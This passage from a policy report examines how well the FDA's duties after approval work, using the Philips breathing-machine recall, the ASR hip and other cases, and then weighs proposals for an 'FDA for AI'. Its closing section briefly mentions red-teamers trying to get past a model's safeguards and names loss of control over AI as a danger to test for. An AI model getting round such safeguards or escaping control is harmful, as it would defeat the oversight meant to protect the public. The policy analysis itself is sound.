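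There are strong reasons to give only some devices extra monitoring, but unpredictability is a poor way to choose them. The screening software in the earlier example always gives the same output for the same scan, so it would not get extra monitoring even though most of its warnings had become false alarms. Repeating the original test would not reveal the problem, because it would use the same patients as before. It would make more sense to choose devices by how much harm an error could do and how far their patients differ from those in the company's tests.

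Coleman and Pencina also want the scheme to be voluntary. They expect companies to join because finding faults early would protect them from lawsuits and damage to their reputation. Some may, but drug companies have often been late with confirmatory trials, although the FDA required them. A company that suspects its device is getting less accurate would have even less reason to volunteer. For the riskiest devices, the FDA could make some monitoring compulsory through section 522 orders. Software that detects bleeding in the brain would probably qualify, because a missed bleed can be fatal.

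## Incident reports and recalls: the Philips breathing machines

Compulsory monitoring helps only if companies report what they find. Device makers have a duty to report adverse events, and the case of Philips Respironics, an American subsidiary of the Dutch company Philips, severely tested that duty. In June 2021 the subsidiary recalled about 15 million breathing machines because of a fault that had drawn complaints for years.

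The recall covered ventilators and machines for sleep apnoea, a disorder in which people repeatedly stop breathing in their sleep. The best-known sleep apnoea machine, the CPAP, blows air through a mask to keep the sleeper's airway open.

### Foam that fell apart

Soon after Philips took over Respironics in 2007, the company began putting polyurethane foam in the machines to make them quieter. The foam can crumble in heat and humidity, and users may then breathe in black particles or invisible chemicals. Reporters at ProPublica and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette found that, as early as June 2010, a customer's machine had come back to the company with "foam particles" in it.

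The company knew by October 2015 that the foam was breaking down, according to the FDA's (2021) report on its inspection of the company's factory. (Such reports list an inspector's observations, not the agency's final findings.) The next month, another Philips company began replacing the affected part in its ventilators. Tests in 2016 showed that the foam deteriorated badly in hot, humid conditions and that another type did far better.

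In April 2018 Philips Respironics opened an internal review of its Trilogy ventilators. The company counted 17 cases and judged harm unlikely, partly because it expected a patient's airways to clear the particles. The inspector objected that people who need a ventilator may not have healthy lungs. In June the company told technicians to replace the foam parts at set intervals, and closed the review. According to the inspector, the company should have reported this correction to the FDA but did not.

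A wider investigation began in June 2019, and by January 2021 the company had concluded in its own assessments that degraded foam could damage cells and might cause cancer. The inspector wrote that senior managers had known of the problem since at least January 2020 and took no further corrective action until April 2021. Philips told ProPublica that it had evaluated complaints case by case and realized only in early 2021 that they might be significant.

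### What reached the FDA

Philips sent the FDA 30 reports between 2011 and April 2021 that it linked to foam breakdown, according to the FDA's *Problems Reported with Recalled Philips Ventilators, BiPAP Machines, and CPAP Machines* (2024). None described an injury or death. Philips had many more complaints in its files, though the number depends on who counted and how.

| Number | What it counts | Who counted |
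|---|---|---|
| 30 | Reports to the FDA, 2011 to April 2021, that Philips linked to foam breakdown | FDA |
| 1,254 | Complaints from 2014 to April 2021 that Philips confirmed as foam breakdown | Philips |
| Over 3,700 | Complaints about the recalled machines that Philips withheld over 11 years | ProPublica |
| Over 222,000 | Complaints since 2008 containing words such as "foam", "airway" or "black" | FDA inspector |

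The largest figure comes from a keyword search, and many of the complaints it found may have been unrelated to the foam. The count of 1,254 confirmed cases is more reliable, although it left out seven of the 17 cases from the 2018 review. The 30 reports suggest that the FDA heard about roughly one in 40 of these confirmed cases.

The manufacturer is the first to judge whether a complaint describes a malfunction dangerous enough to report to the FDA. Philips says it had decided that the complaints did not qualify but later submitted them "out of an abundance of caution". The FDA told ProPublica that the company should have submitted many of them earlier.

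The FDA also failed to act on reports it did have. ProPublica analyzed the agency's database and found hundreds of reports that Philips had submitted before the recall describing problems such as contamination. None led to a public warning. One report from 2011 mentioned a "black substance in the air path" of a ventilator. The FDA replied that debris could have come from outside the machines, and that the reports that mentioned foam did not describe harm to patients.

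That is a fair defence of how the agency treated any single report, but it doesn't explain why nobody followed up the pattern. Patterns can be hard to find in the database. When Philips searched it in early 2021 for foam problems in Trilogy ventilators, it found three reports, although at least 14 of the 17 cases from 2018 had a report.

### Reported deaths

From April 2021 to September 2023, the FDA received more than 116,000 reports linked to the foam, including 561 reports of deaths. As with other adverse event reports, nobody has verified that the device caused these deaths.

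Millions of people used the machines, and many would have died in those years even if the foam were harmless. If there were five million users and 1% died each year, that would be 50,000 deaths a year. The number of reported deaths therefore can't show how many people the foam killed, or whether it killed anyone.

The number of reports also depends on publicity and on when companies file them. Philips submitted many old complaints after the recall, and users who heard the news sent in their own. According to Philips (2023), 93% of the reports alleged a malfunction without serious injury.

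The evidence on harm is still disputed. The foam tested positive for genotoxicity, the ability to damage a cell's genetic material, but Philips says the sleep machines are unlikely to cause appreciable harm. Studies in Canada and France found no higher risk of cancer among users of Philips machines. However, the Canadian study lacked data on how regularly people used them, and the French researchers wanted a larger sample and more time. In emails obtained by ProPublica, the FDA objected that the company's safety analysis did not reflect how people use the machines. Philips' *Respironics FAQ* (2026) reports that further tests requested by the FDA have since confirmed the company's earlier findings, but that testing of the ventilators continues.

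This uncertainty does not excuse the delay. Manufacturers must report malfunctions that could cause serious harm so that the regulator can investigate before anyone has proved that the malfunctions caused harm.

### How patients found out

Philips told the FDA about the problem in April 2021. Late that month it told investors on an earnings call that it had set aside €250 million to deal with the foam. It announced the recall on 14 June, and the FDA issued its own alert on 30 June.

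Many patients had bought their machines through equipment suppliers, so news of the recall had to reach them through those suppliers. MedTech Dive reported that the FDA contacted 182 suppliers and found that 28 (15%) did not know about the recall. The agency emailed Philips about this in September and October 2021 and got no reply. In November the company said it had delivery confirmations for recall notices to 23 of the 28, but could not show whether it had sent them before or after the FDA raised the problem.

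On 10 March 2022, nearly nine months after the recall began, the FDA ordered Philips to notify everyone affected within 45 days. The agency can do this when a device poses an unreasonable risk of substantial harm, but seldom does. Philips replied that it was already doing, or was about to do, what the order required, and that it had reached the "vast majority" of American users.

Patients who did hear about the recall faced a difficult choice. Philips advised people with sleep apnoea to stop using their machines and talk to a doctor, but going without treatment carried its own risks and replacements were scarce. The company expected to finish repairs and replacements in about a year. According to the FDA (2024), in April 2023 it was still advertising a total of 2.46 million "new replacement devices and repair kits", which included kits it had sent only to its own repair centres. Some repaired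 machines had new faults, and work on the ventilators was still unfinished in May 2026.

### The court-ordered settlement

On 9 April 2024 a federal court in Pennsylvania entered a consent decree, a settlement between the government and the company that the court can enforce. The government's complaint alleged that Philips Respironics had broken manufacturing rules and failed to tell the FDA about corrections to its devices. The FDA's *Federal Court Enters Consent Decree Against Philips Respironics* sets out the main terms:

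- The company may not make or sell most new devices at its plants in Pennsylvania and California until it has carried out the recall plan and the FDA confirms that it is following the rules, including those on reporting.
- Patients get a new or repaired machine or, for some models, a partial refund.
- An independent expert reviews the company's tests of the replacement foam.

The company must also hire a safety monitor, undergo inspections for five years and pay the government part of its revenue, according to ProPublica. Separately, it agreed to pay more than $1 billion to settle injury claims, without admitting fault, and at least $479 million to reimburse customers and others for the machines.

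The decree gave the FDA much of what it had sought in May 2022, when it proposed ordering the company to repair, replace or refund the machines. Making those remedies enforceable took almost two more years. The restriction on sales is a serious penalty, but it came about eight and a half years after the complaints of October 2015.

### How typical the case is

The Philips recall was unusual in involving 15 million devices and ending in a consent decree, but a December 2025 GAO audit found similar weaknesses in how the FDA oversees recalls in general. Two senators had requested the audit after the reporting on Philips.

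Between 736 and 865 device recalls began in each fiscal year from 2020 to 2024. Manufacturers, including Philips, started all of them, and nearly always the manufacturer had found the fault itself. This doesn't show how long the manufacturers had known about the faults before they started the recalls.

The FDA has not ordered a device recall since 1992, partly because companies almost always act first. Officials told GAO that the procedure also takes a lot of time and staff. Before the agency can require a recall, it must find a reasonable probability of serious harm or death, order the company to stop distribution and warn users, and offer the company a hearing.

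Relying on voluntary recalls gives the FDA less control over how companies carry them out. In one case the agency wanted a press notice and the manufacturer refused. The FDA can publish its own warning, but patients may then get conflicting advice. In another, the manufacturer wanted only to change a device's instructions, but after several calls and emails with officials it agreed to remove the device.

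The FDA also lacks the staff to check whether recalls are working. Officials said they often don't read companies' progress reports or visit hospitals or suppliers, because they prioritize class I recalls and the early stages of each recall. The FDA had begun hiring three more recall staff and a contractor, but a federal hiring freeze stopped it in early 2025.

Many recalls stay open for years. Of the 3,934 in GAO's study, 2,433 (62%) were still under way, including 880 that had begun before October 2022. The FDA is supposed to close a recall within three months of the company finishing its work, but it missed that target for 74% of the recalls it closed, up from 51% in 2005–2009. The typical class I recall it closed took 610 working days from start to finish, or nearly two and a half years.

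A recall can stay open after the company has fixed the problem, while it waits for the FDA to agree. Trade associations told GAO that this can discourage patients from using a device that is now safe. But when nobody has checked, patients and doctors can't tell whether the device has been fixed or is still faulty.

Late reporting is common too. ProPublica found that in 2022 companies filed more than 232,000 reports, or one in eight, after the 30-day deadline. The public database can hide such delays, because the FDA tells companies that send a follow-up report to update the date on which they learned of the problem, and the public can then no longer see the original date. In a sample of more than 100,000 reports from large manufacturers, one in five had a changed date.

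Incident reporting can work when reports arrive and staff read them. In 2022 FDA staff noticed reports that a silicone breathing tube could block patients' airways, and they warned hospitals. The manufacturer issued its own notice two days later, but it did not tell customers to stop using the tubes until July 2024, after 77 complaints.

### Why companies wait

A patient who finds black specks in a mask sees only one machine and may not know it contains foam. The manufacturer receives complaints from many customers and can test returned machines, so it is usually the first to learn of a pattern. It also has the most to lose by reporting the pattern. In 2020, while Philips was studying the foam, its operating profit from ventilators, CPAP machines and other devices more than doubled to about $800 million.

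In a hypothetical case, a company can recall a product now for $100 million, or keep selling it and risk a $400 million recall in five years. If its managers see only a 20% chance of being forced into the later recall, they will expect waiting to cost $80 million, so waiting looks cheaper. A $200 million fine for late reporting, imposed if the later recall happens, would raise that expected cost to $120 million. So would a 30% chance of the later recall with no fine.

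The record contains no evidence that Philips made such a calculation, and in hindsight the delay was probably expensive, because the company went on selling machines that it later had to recall. But the incentive can influence even honest managers. When the rules let a company judge which complaints to report, managers under commercial pressure can easily persuade themselves that a complaint doesn't count. AI developers required to report their own incidents would face much the same conflict of interest.

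Fines and the threat of discovery both depend on a regulator that can check reports. The FDA receives two to four million adverse event reports a year, and reading even two million at five minutes each would keep more than 90 people busy full time. The agency had about 20 people for this work around 2010 and did not tell ProPublica how many it has now.

### GAO's recommendations and early alerts

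GAO recommended that the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the FDA, work out how many staff the agency needs to handle device recalls. The department agreed. GAO also recommended that the department assess whether the FDA needs the power to change companies' recall plans and, if so, ask Congress for it. The department said only that it would consider this. FDA officials said they might not be able to use new powers without more staff, although clearer notices from companies could save them some work.

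In the same month, two members of Congress introduced a bill to create a standard electronic format for recall alerts, according to ProPublica. The format would help hospitals and doctors receive these alerts, which companies sometimes still send by fax.

The FDA has already made one change to warn the public sooner. In November 2024 it began a pilot of "early alerts" for potentially serious recalls in some specialties, including heart devices, and in September 2025 it announced an expansion, according to the trade magazine 24x7. The FDA can now publish a warning before it has decided how to classify the recall. In one case it did so three working days after the company began the recall. In 2024 the FDA took an average of 32 working days to classify a class I recall, so an early alert can reach patients several weeks sooner.

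With an early alert, Philips users might have learned about the foam not in June 2021 but in April, when the company first contacted the FDA. An alert could not have helped them in the years before then, because the FDA can't issue one until it knows of a problem.

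## Which duties after approval have worked

Six failures recur in the FDA's record:

1. Products reach the market on thin evidence, as ProteGen did on bench tests.
2. Companies finish promised studies late or never, as with many confirmatory drug trials.
3. The maker learns of harm first, as Philips did with its foam.
4. Regulators find approval hard to withdraw, as with Makena.
5. New products inherit faults from older ones, as some 510(k) devices probably did.
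6. Injured people often can't sue, because premarket approval blocks many claims under state law.

Duties after approval are supposed to make up for thin evidence and expose harm before it spreads. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine judged monitoring of devices on sale too poor to support confident conclusions about their safety, according to CEPR's *FDA fails to protect Americans from medical device industry*, a critical think-tank piece. But some duties have worked much better than others. They plausibly work best when the data come from someone other than the maker, when the work begins before approval, and when a company that fails to comply is penalized automatically.

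### Registries and the DePuy ASR hip

Australia's orthopaedic surgeons started a joint replacement registry in 1999, and by mid-2002 it covered the whole country. It records which model each patient receives and whether the patient later needs a revision (another operation on the artificial joint). Registry staff look for models with more than twice the revision rate of comparable ones. If the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, independent surgeons review the figures and advise whether to name the model as an outlier.

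One outlier was the ASR hip from DePuy, part of Johnson & Johnson. It came in two versions, both with metal surfaces that rub together. The resurfacing version, which caps the top of the thighbone, went on sale in Australia in 2003, and the conventional version, which replaces the top of the bone, followed in 2004. The dates below come from *What is happening with hip replacement?* (Graves, 2011), written by a member of the registry's staff, and from a parliamentary inquiry, *High revision rates* (Parliament of Australia).

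| Date | Event | Time before worldwide recall |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Registry publishes first concerns about the resurfacing version | About 4 years |
| September 2007 | Registry tells the regulator that the resurfacing version is an outlier | 2 years 11 months |
| September 2008 | Registry reports the conventional version too | 1 year 11 months |
| December 2009 | DePuy withdraws both versions in Australia | 8 months |
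| August 2010 | DePuy recalls the ASR worldwide, including in the United States | – |

About 93,000 people had received an ASR hip implant, more than 5,500 of them in Australia. There, 10.9% of ASR resurfacing hips needed revision within five years, compared with 4% of other resurfacing hips, according to *Long-Term Outcomes of Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) Implant in Hip Arthroplasty*. The revision rate for the conventional version was 13.6% after six years. In England and Wales, about 13% of patients with the conventional version had a revision within five years. The rate there for all hip replacements was 2.9%, according to *Recall of medical devices*, a notice from Singapore's regulator, HSA.

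A single surgeon could easily have missed the problem. Of 30 patients with the resurfacing version of the ASR, about three would need a revision within five years instead of the usual one, which could be bad luck. Among all 1,167 Australians with that version, the same rates would produce about 127 revisions instead of 47, a difference far too large to be explained by luck.

The United States had no national joint registry at the time. The FDA had cleared the conventional version, and the American recall came eight months after the Australian withdrawal. But the resurfacing version never went on sale in the United States, because the FDA wanted a clinical trial first. DePuy submitted its data in late 2007 and withdrew the application in 2009. For that version, requiring evidence before sale protected Americans better than the registry protected Australians.

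Australia's regulator was also slow to use the registry's warnings. It received the resurfacing figures in September 2007 and asked for them again in February 2008, but its expert group did not review them until May. The group supported a plan for DePuy to train surgeons, on the theory that the implant was hard to fit. It did not meet between June 2008 and December 2009, while officials reviewed their own procedures, including whether they were treating manufacturers fairly. By the time the group discussed the conventional version, DePuy was withdrawing it.

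Surgeons reacted sooner. Many did not want the extra training, and DePuy told the regulator that sales of the resurfacing version had dropped sharply. Graves also credits the registry's early findings with a large fall in the ASR's use in Australia.

By the time of the inquiry, the registry had identified 76 devices with high revision rates, and the regulator had removed 15 from the market. Some of the other 61 may not have needed removal, because a high rate can reflect difficult cases or poor surgical technique. But seven of the 16 artificial hips that the registry named in 2010 had also been on its 2009 list.

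In the British national registry's 2009 report, the ASR had the highest revision rate of any resurfacing hip, 7.5% after three years. It stayed on sale until DePuy withdrew it in August 2010, according to *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants*.

Registries may produce most of their benefits by influencing surgeons, even when regulators are slow. In *Are joint replacement registries cost-effective?*, Okafor, Nghiem and colleagues (2025) estimate the Australian registry's costs up to mid-2022 at AU$42 million and its benefits at AU$434 million, a ratio of about ten to one. Avoided revisions account for AU$280 million of the benefits, better health for AU$130 million, and recalls of faulty implants for only AU$24 million.

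The estimate relies on an earlier comparison of revision rates in countries with and without registries, before and after the registries began. That comparison helps separate a registry's effect from worldwide improvements in surgery. One of the researchers is affiliated with the registry, and some of the inputs are rough, but the registry would pay for itself even if the benefits were several times smaller. Since 2009, Australian law has let the government recover the cost from implant makers, so the industry can fund the registry without controlling the data.

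### Section 522 orders

The FDA has mostly issued section 522 orders, which require companies to study devices already on sale, after problems had begun. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Postmarket Surveillance Study Orders* (Iwaishi and Iwasaki, 2020) found that the orders issued by April 2017 came, on average, about nine years after the device was first cleared or approved. The longest gap was 36 years.

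GAO's *Medical Devices* (2015) examined 392 studies that the FDA had ordered since May 2008. Half were of orthopaedic devices, mainly because of worries about metal-on-metal hips like the ASR.

| Status in February 2015 | Studies |
|---|---|
| Completed | 8 |
| Ongoing and on schedule | 21 |
| Ongoing but delayed | 19 |
| Merged into another study | 108 |
| Ended as no longer relevant | 95 |
| Withdrawn because public data answered the question | 12 |
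| Other, such as device no longer on sale | 129 |

The 2% completion rate slightly understates compliance, because a company with 22 similar hip implants could answer 22 orders with one study. Leaving out the merged studies raises the rate only to 3%. By April 2017, companies had completed 15 of 394 studies, and only one study had led to a recommended label change. The law firm Epstein Becker Green later checked the FDA's database and also found that "surprisingly few" studies were complete.

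Iwaishi and Iwasaki conclude that the orders removed many devices from the market but produced little clinical data. A company may withdraw a device because it doesn't sell enough to justify a study. This protects future patients if the device is bad, but they may also lose a good one. People who already have the implant learn nothing about their own risk.

By February 2013 the FDA had issued 95 orders to 34 makers of pelvic mesh for prolapse. The orders led to three completed studies, two from Boston Scientific and one from Coloplast. The FDA published the final results in 2021 and 2022, but it had already stopped sales of the mesh in April 2019.

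Sales stopped because the FDA had moved prolapse mesh into class III, which gave companies until 5 July 2018 to apply for premarket approval. Eight days after the deadline, the FDA ordered the last maker of mesh for one type of prolapse to stop selling it. Sales of the three remaining products, for other types of prolapse, ended in April 2019, when their applications failed.

Boston Scientific (2019) objected that the decision would severely limit women's treatment options. Surgery had similar results with and without mesh, which gives the objection some support, but the FDA's advisers had said that mesh should outperform surgery without it to justify the extra risks.

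The orders worked better for mini-slings, a newer kind of mesh for incontinence. In 2011 the FDA and its advisers thought nobody had adequately shown that they were safe and effective. The FDA issued 14 orders to seven companies. In April 2024 it reported that, in the completed studies, mini-slings worked as well as standard slings over three years, with similar complications. A review of 30 randomised trials found the same. The manufacturers' studies helped to settle the question, although this took 12 years.

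In February 2016, the FDA ordered a study of Essure, Bayer's contraceptive implant, about 13 years after the device was approved. The agency expected Bayer to enrol 1,400 women with Essure and 1,400 who had their fallopian tubes closed by surgery, according to RAPS's *FDA updates on Essure postmarketing study*. Bayer stopped selling the device at the end of 2018, and the last unused units were returned a year later. Recruitment ended with 340 women in the Essure group and 788 in the surgery group, MedTech Dive reported.

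The first interim results came in July 2020, after sales had ended. Women with Essure tended to have more chronic pelvic pain, abnormal bleeding and further surgery than the comparison group, but about as many pregnancies. In 2022 the FDA rated the study's progress inadequate because Bayer had lost touch with too many participants. It lifted that rating in 2023 after Bayer took steps to improve follow-up, according to MedTech Dive. The FDA's timeline, which runs to March 2025, lists no final results.

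The study therefore can't have ended sales. Demand had fallen as complaints mounted, and in April 2018 the FDA had restricted sales to doctors who agreed to go through a checklist of risks with each patient. Bayer cited business reasons for ending sales.

### Post-approval studies

Essure also had a post-approval study, the kind that the FDA attaches to premarket approval. In 2016 the FDA approved a change to the study so that it would collect more information on removals. The final report, in November 2023, put the ten-year removal rate at 19.5%, including removals for reasons other than complications, according to the FDA's *Information for Patients and Health Care Providers*. This figure is useful to women who still have the implant, but it came 21 years after the FDA approved Essure.

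Companies finish post-approval studies far more often than section 522 studies. GAO counted 313 post-approval studies that the FDA had ordered from January 2007 to February 2015. Companies had completed 62 (20%), and 225 were ongoing. Of the ongoing studies, 43 were behind schedule and many had started too recently to be finished.

Longer follow-up gives a fairer picture of how many studies are completed. *Postmarket Clinical Evidence for High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* (Rathi, Krumholz and colleagues, 2020) tracked 204 studies of 28 devices that the FDA approved in 2010 and 2011. By January 2020, 25 of the 33 studies that the FDA had required were complete (76%), compared with 88 of the other 171 (51%). Requiring a study seems to make completion more likely, although the required studies may also have been easier to finish.

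Only 75 of the 204 studies had publicly reported final results, a median of 5.1 years after the study began. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* says that about one in three FDA-mandated studies were completed and published, but this appears to be the figure for all 204 studies.

Rathi's team found 22 completed post-approval trials designed to show that a device was better than an alternative. Twelve failed to show this, and in two of those the device did worse. A knee injection for arthritis was no better than placebo. Researchers halted a trial of a device for brain aneurysms because many patients died or lost their independence. The paper doesn't report how many of these trials the FDA had required, so the results are stronger evidence for the value of doing research after approval than for the value of requiring it.

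A large required study can also catch faults that a small trial would miss. Since 2008 the FDA has required makers of each new defibrillator lead, the wire that carries a shock to the heart, to follow at least 1,000 patients for five years. If a fault affects one patient in 200 over that time, the chance of seeing at least one case among 1,000 patients is 1 − 0.995^1000, or more than 99%. If it affects one in 1,000, the chance is about 63%. But only 22 of the 313 studies that GAO counted were randomised trials. Most compared patients who had the device with patients who did not, which makes it harder to tell the device's effects from differences between the patients.

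GAO and the FDA both cite slow recruitment as a key reason for delay. Patients and doctors gain little from joining a study of a device they can already get. When a company neglects a required study, the FDA can send warning letters, impose fines or withdraw approval. It had done none of these by 2014, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Effectiveness of medical device postapproval surveillance unclear*, which summarises *Assessing the safety and effectiveness of devices* by Reynolds and colleagues (2014). See's and Kadakia's teams more recently examined recalled heart devices and breakthrough treatments, and still found many required studies behind schedule.

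### Device identifiers

In 2013 the FDA adopted a rule requiring most devices to carry a unique device identifier, a code that identifies the maker, the model and often the batch. After a recall, a hospital could in principle search its records for the code and contact every affected patient.

Nobody seems to have published a reliable national figure for how often hospitals reach patients whose implants are recalled. An identifier helps only if every step works. Suppose that staff record the code for 90% of implants, that 90% of recall notices list the right codes, and that the hospital has current contact details for 80% of patients. If these are independent, the hospital will reach about 65% of the people it should (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8).

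Record-keeping seems to be a weak point. ICIJ's *US government audit identifies ‘challenges’ in FDA’s monitoring of medical devices* (2024) reported that a project to help officials detect safety problems had faltered because health workers kept patchy records. In 2026, 13 years after the FDA's rule on device identifiers, Mooghali and colleagues were still urging health systems to use them to track devices.

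Device identifiers haven't made recalls quick either, although a shortage of FDA staff also contributed to the slow recalls that GAO found. The Australian registry avoids much of the problem because it records the device model at the time of surgery and covers every hospital.

### Approvals that expire

Since 2006 the European Union has been able to grant a conditional marketing authorisation to a medicine for an unmet medical need before the company has complete evidence. The authorisation lasts one year. To renew it, the company must report on the studies it promised, and regulators must agree that the medicine's benefits still outweigh its risks. In theory, this makes a failed drug easier to remove than in the United States, where the FDA needed 30 months of formal proceedings to remove Makena.

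The EU granted 30 conditional authorisations for drugs in the first ten years. By mid-2016, 11 had become full authorisations, companies had withdrawn two for commercial reasons, and 17 were still conditional. The EU had not revoked or suspended any. That could mean that it chose good drugs, or that regulators found it easier to renew an authorisation than to refuse renewal.

The case of Translarna, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, suggests that regulators can find it hard to refuse to renew an authorisation. The EU authorised it conditionally in 2014. A trial missed its main goal in 2015, but the EU renewed the authorisation and asked for another trial. In September 2023 the European Medicines Agency's expert committee advised against a further renewal. The European Commission sent the advice back for reconsideration, and the authorisation did not end until March 2025.

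Translarna could stay on sale for those 18 months because an authorisation remains valid while regulators consider an application to renew it. It lapses automatically only if the company fails to apply. Lee's team proposed AI device clearances that would lapse without confirmatory data. These would need a stricter rule to avoid the same delay.

### Payment tied to evidence

Medicare sometimes pays for a treatment only if the patient joins an approved study or registry, an arrangement it calls coverage with evidence development. A forerunner in the late 1990s covered surgery to remove damaged lung tissue from people with emphysema. Medicare paid for the operation only within a randomised trial, which enrolled 1,218 patients. The results, published in 2003, showed no overall gain in survival, but one group of patients lived longer after surgery and another had an unacceptably high risk of dying.

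Most later schemes have used registries. In 2012 Medicare made enrolment in a registry a condition of paying for heart valves inserted through a catheter. Two medical societies run that registry, which has data on nearly every such procedure in the country. In 2011 researchers used an earlier registry, for implanted defibrillators, to estimate that more than a fifth of the patients who received one did not meet the guidelines for it.

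A hospital that doesn't enrol the patient in the registry doesn't get paid, so the penalty is immediate. The manufacturer also has less control over the results, because hospitals and doctors supply the data. But a registry without a comparison group often can't show whether a treatment works, and a payment rule doesn't guarantee that anyone will find out. Medicare kept this requirement for defibrillators for 13 years, although the registry held little information on patients' long-term outcomes.

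### How the hypothesis holds up

The ASR hip is the best evidence for using data from outside the company, because DePuy had no control over which revisions the registry counted. Philips, by contrast, could choose which complaints about its foam to report. But companies can also produce reliable evidence about their own products. Manufacturers carried out the mini-sling studies, and Makena's maker ran the trial that led to the drug's withdrawal. In both cases the regulator had required the study and read the results.

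Starting to collect data early also seems to help. Confirmatory drug trials already under way at approval were late less often than trials that started afterwards. The Australian registry covered the whole country before the ASR hip went on sale, so staff could follow it from its first patients. Section 522 orders typically came years after clearance, and companies completed few of the studies. Makena is a counterexample. Its trial began 15 months before approval, but the drug still stayed on sale for 12 years.

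The evidence on automatic consequences is mixed. The deadline for prolapse mesh forced a decision that years of study orders had not, and Medicare's payment rule gets patients into registries. Yet European authorisations can stay in force after a failed trial, even though they nominally expire every year. The Australian registry changed what surgeons did without any power to punish anyone, probably because surgeons had other hip implants to choose from and could see how each one performed.

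The ASR case also suggests that someone must be required to act on the findings by a set date, a condition the hypothesis leaves out. Regulators in Australia and Britain had good independent data on the hip, but it stayed on sale in both countries until DePuy withdrew it.

Hardly any of this evidence is experimental, and no regulator has assigned these duties to companies at random. The FDA tends to order studies of devices it is already worried about, so simply comparing devices with and without a duty can make a useful duty look harmful. Okafor and colleagues' estimate, which compares countries, comes closest to isolating the effect of a duty. Most of the other evidence consists of individual cases and counts of completed studies. The ratings below are therefore rough judgements of how well the evidence shows that each duty helps patients.

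| Duty | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Registries | Australian registry reported the ASR almost three years before the worldwide recall; estimated benefits were ten times the costs | Moderate |
| Section 522 orders | Companies had completed 15 of 394 studies by 2017; many devices left the market | Weak |
| Post-approval studies | Companies completed 25 of 33 within about ten years; many results of research after approval stayed unpublished | Weak to moderate |
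| Device identifiers | No reliable figure for tracing; patchy records | Very weak |
| Approvals that expire | 11 of 30 European authorisations became full in ten years; Translarna took 18 months to remove | Weak |
| Payment tied to evidence | One informative randomised trial of lung surgery; large heart registries with few firm answers | Weak to moderate |
| Confirmatory trials under way before approval | Fewer late trials and earlier answers for drugs | Moderate |
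| Reporting by manufacturers | Philips sent the FDA few of its complaints about foam; prompt reports on a breathing tube led to a warning | Weak |

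## The proposal of an FDA for AI, and how far the comparison holds

Most of the duties in the FDA's record begin once a product is on sale. People who call for an "FDA for AI" usually mean the earlier decision, in which officials can refuse to allow the product to be sold.

### Where the idea came from

Andrew Tutt's article "An FDA for Algorithms", which predates ChatGPT, likened opaque algorithms to complex drugs, whose effects are also hard to predict from their ingredients. In testimony to a Senate subcommittee in 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called for an agency that would license the most capable AI systems and revoke licences when necessary.

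Later that year, *Safe before sale* (2023), a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, worked out the comparison in detail, drawing on interviews with 20 experts. It rates foundation models as at least as complex and novel as class III medical devices, with risks that could be just as severe. The institute wanted to borrow four things from the FDA: scrutiny that rises with risk and novelty, contact with developers from an early stage, wide access to their data, and "approval gates" at which the developer has to justify approval. It recommended a gate for the model and, in high-risk fields, another for each product built on it.

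*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), from the American AI Now Institute, is more doubtful. It calls an FDA for AI a "blunt metaphor" and takes no position on whether to create a new agency. It argues that the FDA's methods suit finished applications, because someone can check whether a product works for its purpose. For the underlying model, it doubts that anyone can list the possible harms in advance, and suggests looking to how financial regulators handle systemic risk. It also notes that the FDA's power drops sharply once a product is on the market, which the record on recalls and late studies supports.

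*Certified Safe* (2024) comes closest to a working design, though its main model is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. A developer would need permission before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. During training, the regulator would list requirements and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. Only a model that passed these tests could be sold, with conditions on its use.

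By 2026 the idea had reached the White House. In May Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, said officials were considering an order under which models would be released after being "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The president's chief of staff soon played this down. In June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding tests modelled on the FAA's. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, backed an FDA-style system in October, according to Shibu's *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026). Others preferred a body like FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of American stockbrokers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested in July that the industry and the administration might soon agree on such a body.

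### What to test, and for which uses

Before a drug trial starts, the company and the FDA can agree on an endpoint, such as survival after five years. There is no agreed equivalent for the safety of a general-purpose model. Two of the five main obstacles in *Certified Safe* come from this gap, because a regulator would need both a complete list of requirements and experiments that reliably test them. When OpenAI proposed a testing scheme in 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) pointed out that the risk thresholds and the institutions to assess them did not yet exist. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that summer that officials had held back two models without anyone knowing what would make them safe enough to release (Londoño 2026, in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*).

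Supporters can answer that the FDA did not start with good endpoints either. In 1937 an American company checked a new liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance, then put it on sale. The solvent was poisonous, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety. AI Now's researchers argue that such requirements create knowledge, because companies had little reason to find out how their drugs worked until they needed the evidence to sell them.

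The task also gets easier if the regulator tests for fewer dangers. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would limit the tests to four: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A regulator could at least write tests for each of these.

Even so, such a test would be a surrogate endpoint, and probably a worse one than tumour shrinkage. Before Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, testers spent thousands of hours trying to get past its safeguards. None found a universal method, one that unlocks a broad range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic still thought somebody was likely to find one eventually, as it wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Unlike a heart with a pacemaker, attackers study a model's safeguards and adapt to them. A clean result from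 a few weeks of testing is therefore weak evidence about what many more people will manage over a year.

Another difficulty is that the FDA judges a device for its intended use, while a model has what Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, two long-standing critics of an FDA for AI, call an "infinite number of perfectly safe and often very valuable uses" (*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*). This objection is weaker for grave dangers. The FDA can reject a poisonous drug without studying every illness it might treat, and a regulator could likewise block a model that helps people make biological weapons without assessing all its other uses.

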